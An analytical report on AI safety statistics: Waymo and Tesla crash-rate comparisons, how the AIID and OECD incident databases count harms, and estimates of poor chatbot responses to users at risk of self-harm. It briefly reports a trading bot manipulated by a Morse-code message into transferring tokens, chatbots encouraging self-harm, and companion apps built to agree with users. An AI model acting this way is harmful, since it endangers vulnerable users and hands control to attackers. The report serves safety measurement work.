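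Waymo's advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused an injury, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, a reduction of 48%. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but would have been about a sixth of the human ones. Robotaxis still have fewer rear-end crashes per mile than human drivers, which the shares alone don't show. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, makes the same distinction, noting that if one type falls by more than the total, its share shrinks and the other types make up a larger share.

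The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles than the web page. The first of two papers by Waymo's researchers, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo. The web page uses the same general methods, but reviewers haven't examined each update.

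### Whether outsiders can trust the company's figures

Waymo has a stake in the result, and its own employees chose the outcomes and the benchmarks. But outsiders can redo much of the work because Waymo publishes its mileage for each city and the NHTSA report number of every crash it counts. Waymo could face penalties for failing to report crashes to NHTSA, and most of the serious crashes also leave police records that someone could check.

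The IIHS study is the strongest outside check so far. It used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, although it is a preprint and covers only 2021 to 2024. It is also not completely independent. Two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind, and the study relies on narratives that companies wrote and on Waymo's mileage figures. But Waymo's crash rate in the study would match that of human drivers only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported.

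Comparing insurance claims avoids the need for police reports. Researchers at Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. Their second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this second study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

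Liability claims also come closer to measuring responsibility. If a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo, the claim will normally be against that driver, so this study wouldn't count the crash against Waymo, although the police-based studies would. But few outsiders can see insurers' files, and because Waymo was involved, the study doesn't fully answer the objection about company authorship.

### Choosing which human drivers to compare

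The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low" when it reported the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a robotaxi safe, but they defend it as a measure of how people really drive. The average is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what will happen if robotaxis replace ordinary driving. A regulator deciding whether a particular crash was avoidable should compare the car with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has made such comparisons in other research, but nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

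Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Modern cars often brake automatically and protect people better in a crash, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from the vehicle rather than its driving software. The second Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo only with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

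The choice of roads is harder to deal with, and San Francisco is the best example. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS study found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures differ partly because they cover different outcomes. For injury crashes, the IIHS study found a reduction of about 76%, but this was based on just five Waymo crashes, so the 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 92%. Chance alone could account for the remaining gap between 76% and 90%.

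But the two human benchmarks also differ greatly. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark toward the busy streets where its cars drive. Many police records in California lack coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match some crashes to the area by place name. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the right one for San Francisco, but an independent group should test how much the result changes with different boundaries.

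Waymo matches areas and broad types of road, not individual journeys, so Quartz (2026) overstated the match when it described the human drivers as "traveling identical routes". In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although police had not recorded the limit for about a quarter of the human crashes. If Waymo drove mostly on slow streets, its crashes would tend to be less severe however well the software worked. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which may mean that it did more of its driving at night. Nobody can adjust for either difference without knowing how many miles each group drove in those conditions.

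Quartz also reported the objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. The results therefore can't be applied to country roads, snow or freeways, and even a new city has to be studied separately. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the exception. But Waymo had only two reportable crashes there in 555,000 miles, so the interval for its rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 3.5, and Waymo's true rate in Austin could be much lower or much higher than that.

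Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. Of these, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the others, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would rise from 21 to about 29. If crashes with known injuries rose in the same proportion, from 14 to about 19, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 81%. Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in air bag crashes is 82%. This suggests that empty cars account for only a small part of the overall difference.

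### Software changes during the count

Waymo adds all its driverless miles together, including those driven by older software. This gives it enough crashes for a statistical test, but the combined rate can hide a sudden problem. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, then installs new software that doubles the rate. After another 20 million miles, the fleet has had 144 crashes in 220 million miles, and its combined rate has risen only from 0.60 to 0.65 per million.

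An analyst who looked at the new software separately would find 24 crashes instead of the 12 expected at the old rate. The interval for 24 is 15.4 to 35.7, which excludes 12, so the change would be clear. But at Waymo's current rate of about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 20 million miles would produce an average of 0.2 such crashes. A doubling to 0.4 would almost certainly go unnoticed. Waiting for enough serious crashes to detect the change would take too long, so Waymo needs to test new software before releasing it.

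Combined totals can also make safety appear to improve. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes after about 170 million miles and, in its June 2026 update, a 94% reduction after 220 million. The latest figure is 95%. If the human benchmark stayed at about 0.21 crashes per million miles, all three percentages are consistent with the same three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected number that grew from about 36 to 47 and then 58.

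That would mean no new confirmed serious-injury crash in the first half of 2026, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 21. It would be an excellent result if it holds up. But police reports are most likely to be missing for the most recent crashes, so an analyst should check whether later updates add cases from those months.

The set of cities has changed too. Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparison in 2025 because it had driven too few miles there, and added it in 2026. Waiting for enough miles avoids meaningless results like the one in Austin, but it also leaves the first months in a new city out of the headline figure, when unfamiliar streets might cause more crashes. A separate figure combining the first few million miles in each city would help to show whether they do.

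### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's *Vehicle Safety Report* makes a simpler comparison. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles in Teslas using Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas not using it. It put the US average at one for every 702,000 miles. Tesla counts crashes in which an air bag or another active restraint deployed, including crashes that happened up to five seconds after Autopilot switched off.

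Critics object mainly to the mix of roads. Drivers have used Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are less common. In an invented example, human drivers have one air bag crash per five million miles on highways and one per million miles elsewhere, and a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety at all:

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on highways | 90% | 30% |
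| Crashes in 10 million miles | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Miles per crash | 3.6 million | 1.3 million |

The useless system appears to be 2.7 times as safe as driving without it. Drivers may make it look safer still by switching it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so that they drive the hardest miles without it. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) tries to correct Tesla's earlier figures for road type and driver age, and finds that little or none of Autopilot's apparent advantage remains.

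Tesla's figure of 6.36 million miles may partly reflect a real benefit, because the gap between it and 993,000 is larger than the gap in this example. But outsiders can't separate that benefit from the effect of road choice without detailed mileage, and Tesla withholds most of the crash narratives that would help them check its count. Even a fair comparison would measure the system and an attentive human together, whereas Waymo's driverless miles measure how well the software drives alone.

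Motorhead's count of 950 air bag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance has a 95% interval of about 890 to 1,010, so chance hardly matters. To compare the crash rate with that of human drivers, we still need the mileage, split between highways and other roads, and a human benchmark for each.

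## Testing news-based AI incident databases against mandatory reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) depend mainly on news coverage, and usually nobody can check how well that coverage matches actual events. Automated vehicles are an exception, because California requires the companies that test them to report their collisions. In April 2026, researchers compared AIID with those reports and found almost no agreement.

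### How editors build AIID

In AIID, a report is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is an event that one or more reports describe. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The figure in the title of a May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), is the number of reports.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five conditions for an incident:

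- a specific event took place
- an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which model
- the AI helped to cause the harm
- someone or something came to harm, or nearly did
- at least one source supports the essential facts

AIID's editors decide whether AI helped cause a harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event usually counts as a near harm only if someone or something outside the system prevented the damage. AIID counts an incident when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and stops itself. Editors record allegations without judging whether they are true, which is why many AIID titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

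A danger that has not yet led to a known event is classed separately, as an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, partly because of cases like Israel's use of facial recognition at checkpoints. AIID had received at least nine reports about it, but editors were waiting for a known misidentification of a Palestinian before recording an incident. A system can therefore misidentify people for years and still be classed as an issue if nobody documents a case.

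McGregor and colleagues also introduced the variant, a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Without it, editors would have to write up every misidentification at every checkpoint. Variants share the number of the original incident, so a fault that recurs 1,000 times could add only one to the total. Editors may still create a new incident if grouping the events would hide important differences, so the total depends partly on their judgment.

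Later news about the same event doesn't create a new incident in the AIID. For example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and articles about the crash, the penalty and the criminal case would all belong to one incident.

By the end of July 2026, AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618. Atherton (2026), in the August *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incidents in three months but warned against reading clusters among them as trends. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Reports of manipulated election videos there had led Atherton to search older local coverage, so the cluster reflects that search as well as events in Kosovo.

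### How AIM sorts the news automatically

AIM leaves most of these decisions to software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day:

1. Event Registry, a service that groups news articles about the same event, processes over 150,000 articles. AIM takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
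3. The models classify each article separately, and the group takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles in highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. One AIM entry from December 1, 2026 is titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI", a forecast that AIID's rules would normally exclude. In early December, the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on AIM's website, 12 times AIID's number of incidents. Because AIM's total includes hazards, this doesn't mean that AIM had found 12 times as much harm.

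AIM also collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The Cruise crash could therefore produce separate entries for the crash, the penalty and the criminal case, unless the similarity check caught them. AIM's growth rate is also unclear, because the OECD's description gives its average daily output as about 10 entries in one place and 30 in another.

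The OECD points out that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure the rate of harm, since it would fall if companies launched twice as many products and journalists covered them all, even if AI hurt just as many people. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more careful with the same data, sorting it into 14 themes and treating it as a record of media coverage.

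### One person or millions in a single entry

An AIID incident can be almost any size. Atherton's February 2026 *AI Incident Roundup* lists all of these as single incidents, most of them with a "reportedly" or "allegedly":

| Incident | Extent of the harm |
|---|---|
| A Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco | One animal |
| A couple in Ottawa fell for a deepfake of Elon Musk | Two people, who lost CA$177,023 |
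| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | At least 19 events |
| Deepfake adverts defrauded investors in Sweden | 5,000 people, who lost 500 million kronor |
| A teenager in Japan used an AI-generated program to steal data | 7.3 million customers |

If AIID gave each Swedish investor a separate entry, its total would roughly quadruple.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that editors can't simply count victims, because journalists and investigators often describe many events together without enough detail to separate them. For example, one AIID incident covers an NHTSA investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes, whereas another covers only the death in Tempe.

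Other harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm started to affect decisions, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. AIID counts the whole scandal as one incident, although Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that each family's case could also be an incident. When a recommendation algorithm spreads false claims about an election, it may be impossible to identify any individual victim.

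The current rules also let editors record the same harm twice. Editors may create one incident record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single video within it, if both are useful to someone searching the database. Anyone adding up victims would need to find these overlaps first.

### Comparing AIID with California's collision reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham and seven colleagues, tested whether AIID's count rises and falls with the number of real collisions. The result was unflattering to AIID, although one of the colleagues, McGregor, runs the organization behind it.

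The study found 75 automated-vehicle incidents in AIID, based on 565 news reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. There were none in 73 of those 128 months. The study then compared AIID with California's collision reports from January 2019 onward, and found zero to four incidents a month in AIID and zero to 22 collisions a month in California's reports.

The researchers first calculated the correlation, which measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. For AIID and California, it was 0.123. Squaring that gives 0.015, so one series accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news can be slow to appear, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation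 was 0.199, with AIID two months behind, and none was statistically significant.

The second comparison sorted months into six phases like those that health agencies use for epidemics. They include "rapid expansion", in which incidents are increasing quickly, and "endemic and mitigated", in which incidents continue at a lower level because safeguards are working. Fixed rules determined each month's phase from how high its count was and whether the count was rising. When the rules were applied separately to the two records, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% if the labels were shuffled at random.

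Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could have exceeded it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.062 is close to nothing.

The researchers used an algorithm to find the dates when the average of each series shifted. It found five shifts in California's records and three in AIID, but only two dates matched. The biggest discrepancy followed Cruise's suspension of its service in October 2023. Cruise's collision reports in California dropped from six to eight a month to nearly zero, but AIID showed no such drop. Its average number of incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to heavier media coverage, though the rise wasn't statistically significant.

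### Problems with the comparison

The two records cover different sets of events. AIID's 75 incidents come from many places and include some involving Teslas with driver assistance, while California's reports cover companies testing automated vehicles in that state. One of the 75 concerns directions from the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerns claims that Tesla had misrepresented its technology. Neither would appear in California's collision reports. The two records would therefore differ even if journalists covered every collision in California.

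AIID's small numbers also made a high correlation unlikely. Suppose California has nine collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and newspapers cover a random one in 15 of them. That coverage would be an unbiased sample, but its monthly counts would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the full record. The actual correlation was 0.123, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.33. The whole interval is below 0.4, so small numbers probably explain only part of the poor result.

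Kappa has a similar problem. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rules put all of those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California was never in that phase because it had at least one collision every month (which contradicts the paper's own range of zero to 22), so the two records couldn't agree in any of those 46 months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That agreement is still poor, but it is better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests.

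The paper also wrongly describes the period from January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, when it is 74. The researchers seem to have used 85 in their calculations, because 13 matches out of 85 is 15.3% and no whole number out of 74 gives that percentage. Their numbering of the months elsewhere fits a start in January 2019. If the 85 months began then, the comparison ran until January 2026, and the researchers may have treated the 11 months after their AIID data ended as months without incidents. Leaving those months out would raise kappa only to about 0.07, so the mistake probably doesn't matter much.

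A more serious weakness is that the comparison counts a scraped bumper the same as a death. Newspapers are much more likely to cover deaths, so AIID could include nearly all fatal crashes and hardly any minor ones. The researchers tried to adjust for severity, but the AIID field they used rates impact on national security. It classed 72 of the 75 incidents, including the Tempe death, as negligible or minor.

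A better test would be to check whether AIID includes the crash described in each of California's collision reports. A small team could check the study's 793 reports in a few weeks. This would show what fraction of reported crashes AIID includes at each level of severity, which would be far more useful than a correlation between monthly totals.

The researchers also looked for a trend in AIID incidents per million automated miles in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the rate fell by 0.023 each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. They suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the true rate were flat, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The 39 incidents in the data are too few to tell whether the rate fell or stayed the same.

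### Whether experts can do better than the software

Abraham and colleagues accept that software can't work out the phases from AIID alone, but they argue that well-informed people can use the database to reach sound judgments. To illustrate this, they read the AIID incidents that happened in California and didn't involve Teslas, without using the state's collision reports. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven.

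The researchers identified three turning points. Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, marked the arrival of the risk in California, a crash in June 2022 marked Cruise's expansion, and the dragging of a pedestrian in October 2023 led to Cruise's withdrawal. They said these turning points captured two of the most important shifts in the collision records.

The shifts the algorithm found only loosely match the dates the experts chose. The nearest ones, in December 2021 and August 2023, came six months and two months before those dates. The 2016 date can't be checked because the collision series starts in 2019.

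The example is also a weak test. The researchers already knew what had happened to Waymo and Cruise, and their paper includes an analysis of the records they had put aside. No independent panel repeated the exercise, and nobody scored the experts' answers as the researchers had scored the software's. The researchers also assumed that the cars don't become more dangerous, but whether they do is the question a regulator would most want to answer. They admit that their reasoning found changes in where companies operated, not in underlying risk, yet they conclude that a person can make "grounded declarations of incident risk" this way.

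Their example makes it plausible that a careful reader of AIID could work out roughly when a robotaxi fleet arrived and left. To support the larger claim, they could give several panels the AIID incidents for a technology whose mandatory records the panels have not seen, and have each panel write down its judgment before anyone opens those records.

In a May 2026 talk, McGregor described a simpler approach, in which experts decide only whether use of a technology is growing and whether harm per unit of use is rising or falling. McGregor said that use of automated cars is growing and their harm per mile is falling. The studies of Waymo's crashes and mileage support the claim about harm per mile much better than AIID does.

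### How a blog post became a "study"

Atherton's February 2026 blog post, a roundup of 108 new incidents, had a section headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues identify the blog post as the source of the "study". They think the episode shows how much the public wants such judgments, and that those who make them have a responsibility to get them right.

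The word "industrial" comes from the post, which describes an "industrial fraud stack". Atherton had noticed the same pattern from Thailand to Malta: a fake video of a famous person promotes an investment, social media spreads it, and victims transfer money. The post describes this pattern well, and "industrial scale" seems a fair description of at least one case, the one in Sweden with 5,000 investors.

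But the post doesn't measure how common deepfake fraud is. Showing that deepfakes are the default method would require knowing what share of all frauds use them, and AIID collects only frauds that involve AI. The 108 incidents weren't a random sample, and they weren't all recent, since one dated from 2020.

Abraham and colleagues' analysis of deepfakes shows how much conclusions can depend on the denominator. AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, the highest rate of any period they studied. After they adjusted for public interest in deepfakes and for the popularity of eight free deepfake programs, measured by the "stars" users gave them on GitHub, the level was close to its long-term average.

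This isn't strong evidence that the danger has levelled off. Stars are an unreliable measure of how many fraudsters use a program, since fraudsters don't have to star it and some of the people who do may never use it. The statistical model also removed a general trend over time, which would tend to bring the later months closer to the average. The paper leaves open whether the risk returned to normal.

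### What a news-based count can support

AIID is much better at showing that a kind of harm exists, because one well-documented case is enough. It can also include events that mandatory crash reports leave out. One Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another reportedly carried a passenger in Los Angeles while someone else was trapped in the trunk. Neither event was a collision, so neither would have to appear in NHTSA's or California's crash files.

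News reports can also describe how a system failed in enough detail for engineers to act on. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Developers who read about the case can test other bots for the same weakness without knowing how often such attacks happen.

The databases can also provide a minimum count if someone checks the entries first. For example, AIID has one entry for the school bus incident, but an analyst could count at least 19 events from it, because Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped buses at least that many times. The analyst would also have to remove overlapping entries and any allegation that later proved false. AIM's total of 19,533 needs more work than AIID's to serve as a minimum, because it includes hazards that never hurt anyone and may count the same event more than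 once.

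## Estimating the rate of AI harm when most cases go unreported

A news-based database can at best give a minimum count of AI harms, while a harm rate also has to include unreported cases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to estimate these cases from public information. AIID's McGregor is one of its seven authors. The method estimates whether the rate is rising or falling, because the exact rate usually can't be determined, and it includes a rule for when to give no answer.

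### A question in four parts

The analyst begins with a question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For the invented warehouse, the question could be how many workers (subject) who spend time within reach of a robot (opportunity) need a doctor after contact with one (risk event) each year (timeframe). The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator.

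A question can be too narrow for the available data. Few database entries would match a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, but many would nearly match, such as cases of adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat many near matches as a sign that the question may need to be broader.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

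| Tier | Basis for the estimate | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | One authoritative source has the number, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combined partial sources | Several incomplete sources together give a rough number |
| 3 | Expert judgment | No public figures exist, but experts can give a plausible range |
| 4 | No estimate | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

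The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves. The last step is to classify the harm by the direction of both trends:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or unclear, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of the trends, so a harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, if use grows faster than the rate falls.

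Three of the five worked examples ended as unclassifiable, including one on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies. Abstaining was clearly right in the cyberattack case. Recorded data breaches at those companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so there was no usable denominator either.

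### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues first used a language model to search AIID. It found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2024 entries described two harmful events and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event.

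One of the two was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Those users belong in the denominator, because a case counts as harm only if the chatbot responded badly, so 10,014 is not a safe minimum. The search program is also supposed to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had only two. The paper still cites the database counts as support for a rise in harm.

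AIM produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composites and duplicates left one case in 2024 and three in 2025. A later composite entry in AIM, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), summarizes a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients that found apparent harm from chatbots in only 38 of them. A program could mistake the 54,000 for a count of victims and overstate the number by a factor of about 1,400.

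Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from AIID and a similar collection. They warn that such databases are unlikely to capture harms that build up without a single triggering event.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimate from other figures, in five steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025.
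2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States.
3. They divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
4. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
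5. They multiplied by an assumed share of poor responses: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The average for 2024 was about 53 million weekly users, and 53 million × 0.15% × 52 weeks is 4.1 million conversations. The published results are rounded:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
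| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of responses that were poor | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, so the classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence.

The researchers gave the harm estimates an uncertainty factor of two and the exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true number is between half and double the estimate. A program then repeatedly drew random values within these limits and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

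The method deliberately sets the 58.6% for "mitigating" below the estimated probability that the rate fell. With these inputs, the rate falls by more than about 5% in 82% of draws and rises by more than 5% in 14%. The method uses the difference, 68%, as the confidence in the direction and assigns the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable". It then splits the 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the ratio 82 to 14. All of these numbers depend on the factors, which were rough guesses. With a factor of four for harm instead of two, "unclassifiable" would get about 57% and "mitigating" 31%.

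### Where the falling rate comes from

Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of poor responses by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share. Dividing poor responses by conversations therefore gives that assumed share, which fell from 60% to 33%. Nobody observed this fall in real conversations, and it would be the same if the true number of conversations were ten times lower in both years.

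Splitting 2025 into its three parts, using the same user figures, shows when the assumed improvement happened:

| Part of 2025 | Relevant conversations | Assumed poor share | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| Whole year | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

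For the first seven months, the rate was the same as in 2024. It dropped when OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August, and again after an update in October. On these assumptions, poor responses peaked at about 640,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December. The paper classifies total harm as rising, although it would have been falling steeply by the end of the year. The paper acknowledges that its classifier can't detect a reversal within a period.

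The assumed shares come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found that the October version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them and the August version in 77%. It chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and warned that the error rates did not represent average everyday use. The 60% for GPT-4o is even less certain, because OpenAI published much of its data on older models in relative terms or in graphs.

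A hard test exaggerates how often a chatbot fails, and it can also exaggerate how much the chatbot has improved. Suppose one real conversation in ten is as hard as those in the test, and every model responds poorly in 2% of the rest. If the share of poor responses on the test drops from 60% to 8%, that is a fall of 87%. In real use, the share would drop from 7.8% to 2.6%, a fall of 67%.

OpenAI's other evidence supports an improvement but doesn't establish its exact size. OpenAI estimated that, in everyday traffic, responses fell short of its guidelines 65% less often after the October update than with the August version. Clinicians who rated answers to challenging conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, though any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If the share of poor responses had dropped by 52% in August and stayed there, it would have been 43%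 for the whole of 2025 instead of 33%.

The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every other company. Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. Companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, are designed to agree with their users. If ChatGPT improved as assumed but all other chatbots stayed at 60%, the overall share for 2025 would again be about 43%. Someone who uses two chatbots also counts twice.

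The 0.15% is itself uncertain. OpenAI explains that catching enough of these rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. Mengesha and colleagues also used this single estimate, from October 2025, for every week of both years, so their exposure trend doesn't reflect any change in what people talk to chatbots about.

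The 4 million total counts poor responses, not injuries or people. OpenAI's figure is for users in a given week, so a person who had such a conversation every week would add 52 to the annual total. A response can also break OpenAI's guidelines without hurting anyone, and these figures can't be used to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death. The example makes it fairly likely that ChatGPT's responses improved in late 2025, but it doesn't provide a rate of self-harm.

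### When a constant bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels when the analyst compares two periods. The formula for comparing robotaxis with human drivers also works for two periods of the same record:

recorded change in the rate = true change × later reporting fraction ÷ earlier reporting fraction

If the two reporting fractions are equal, they cancel, whether they are both 5% or both 50%. In this invented example, the true rate falls by 40%:

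| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million | |
| True harms | 1,000 | 1,200 | |
| True harms per million | 100 | 60 | 40% lower |
| Reports per million, if 5% are reported in both years | 5 | 3 | 40% lower |
| Reports per million, if the share rises from 5% to 10% | 5 | 6 | 20% higher |

A widely reported lawsuit could easily double the share of cases that reach a database. In the last row, that doubling is enough to make a product look more dangerous even though it became safer.

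The automated-vehicle example in the same paper doesn't fully meet the condition. The researchers divided the 537 incidents in NHTSA's files for 2024 and the 1,021 for 2025 by an estimated 57 million and 187 million miles, and found that the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. They treated the counts as accurate to within about 10% and gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor bumps and most duplicates. If half of the 2025 incidents came after the change, and the new rules had reduced the number reported in that period by 30%, the 2025 rate under the old rules would have been about 6.6, a fall of 30% instead of 43%.

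News-based counts have no fixed rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, says that public attention brings more reports to AIID, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It considers the second effect probably much stronger. If so, the number of AIID incidents per use of AI would fall over time even if AI became no safer.

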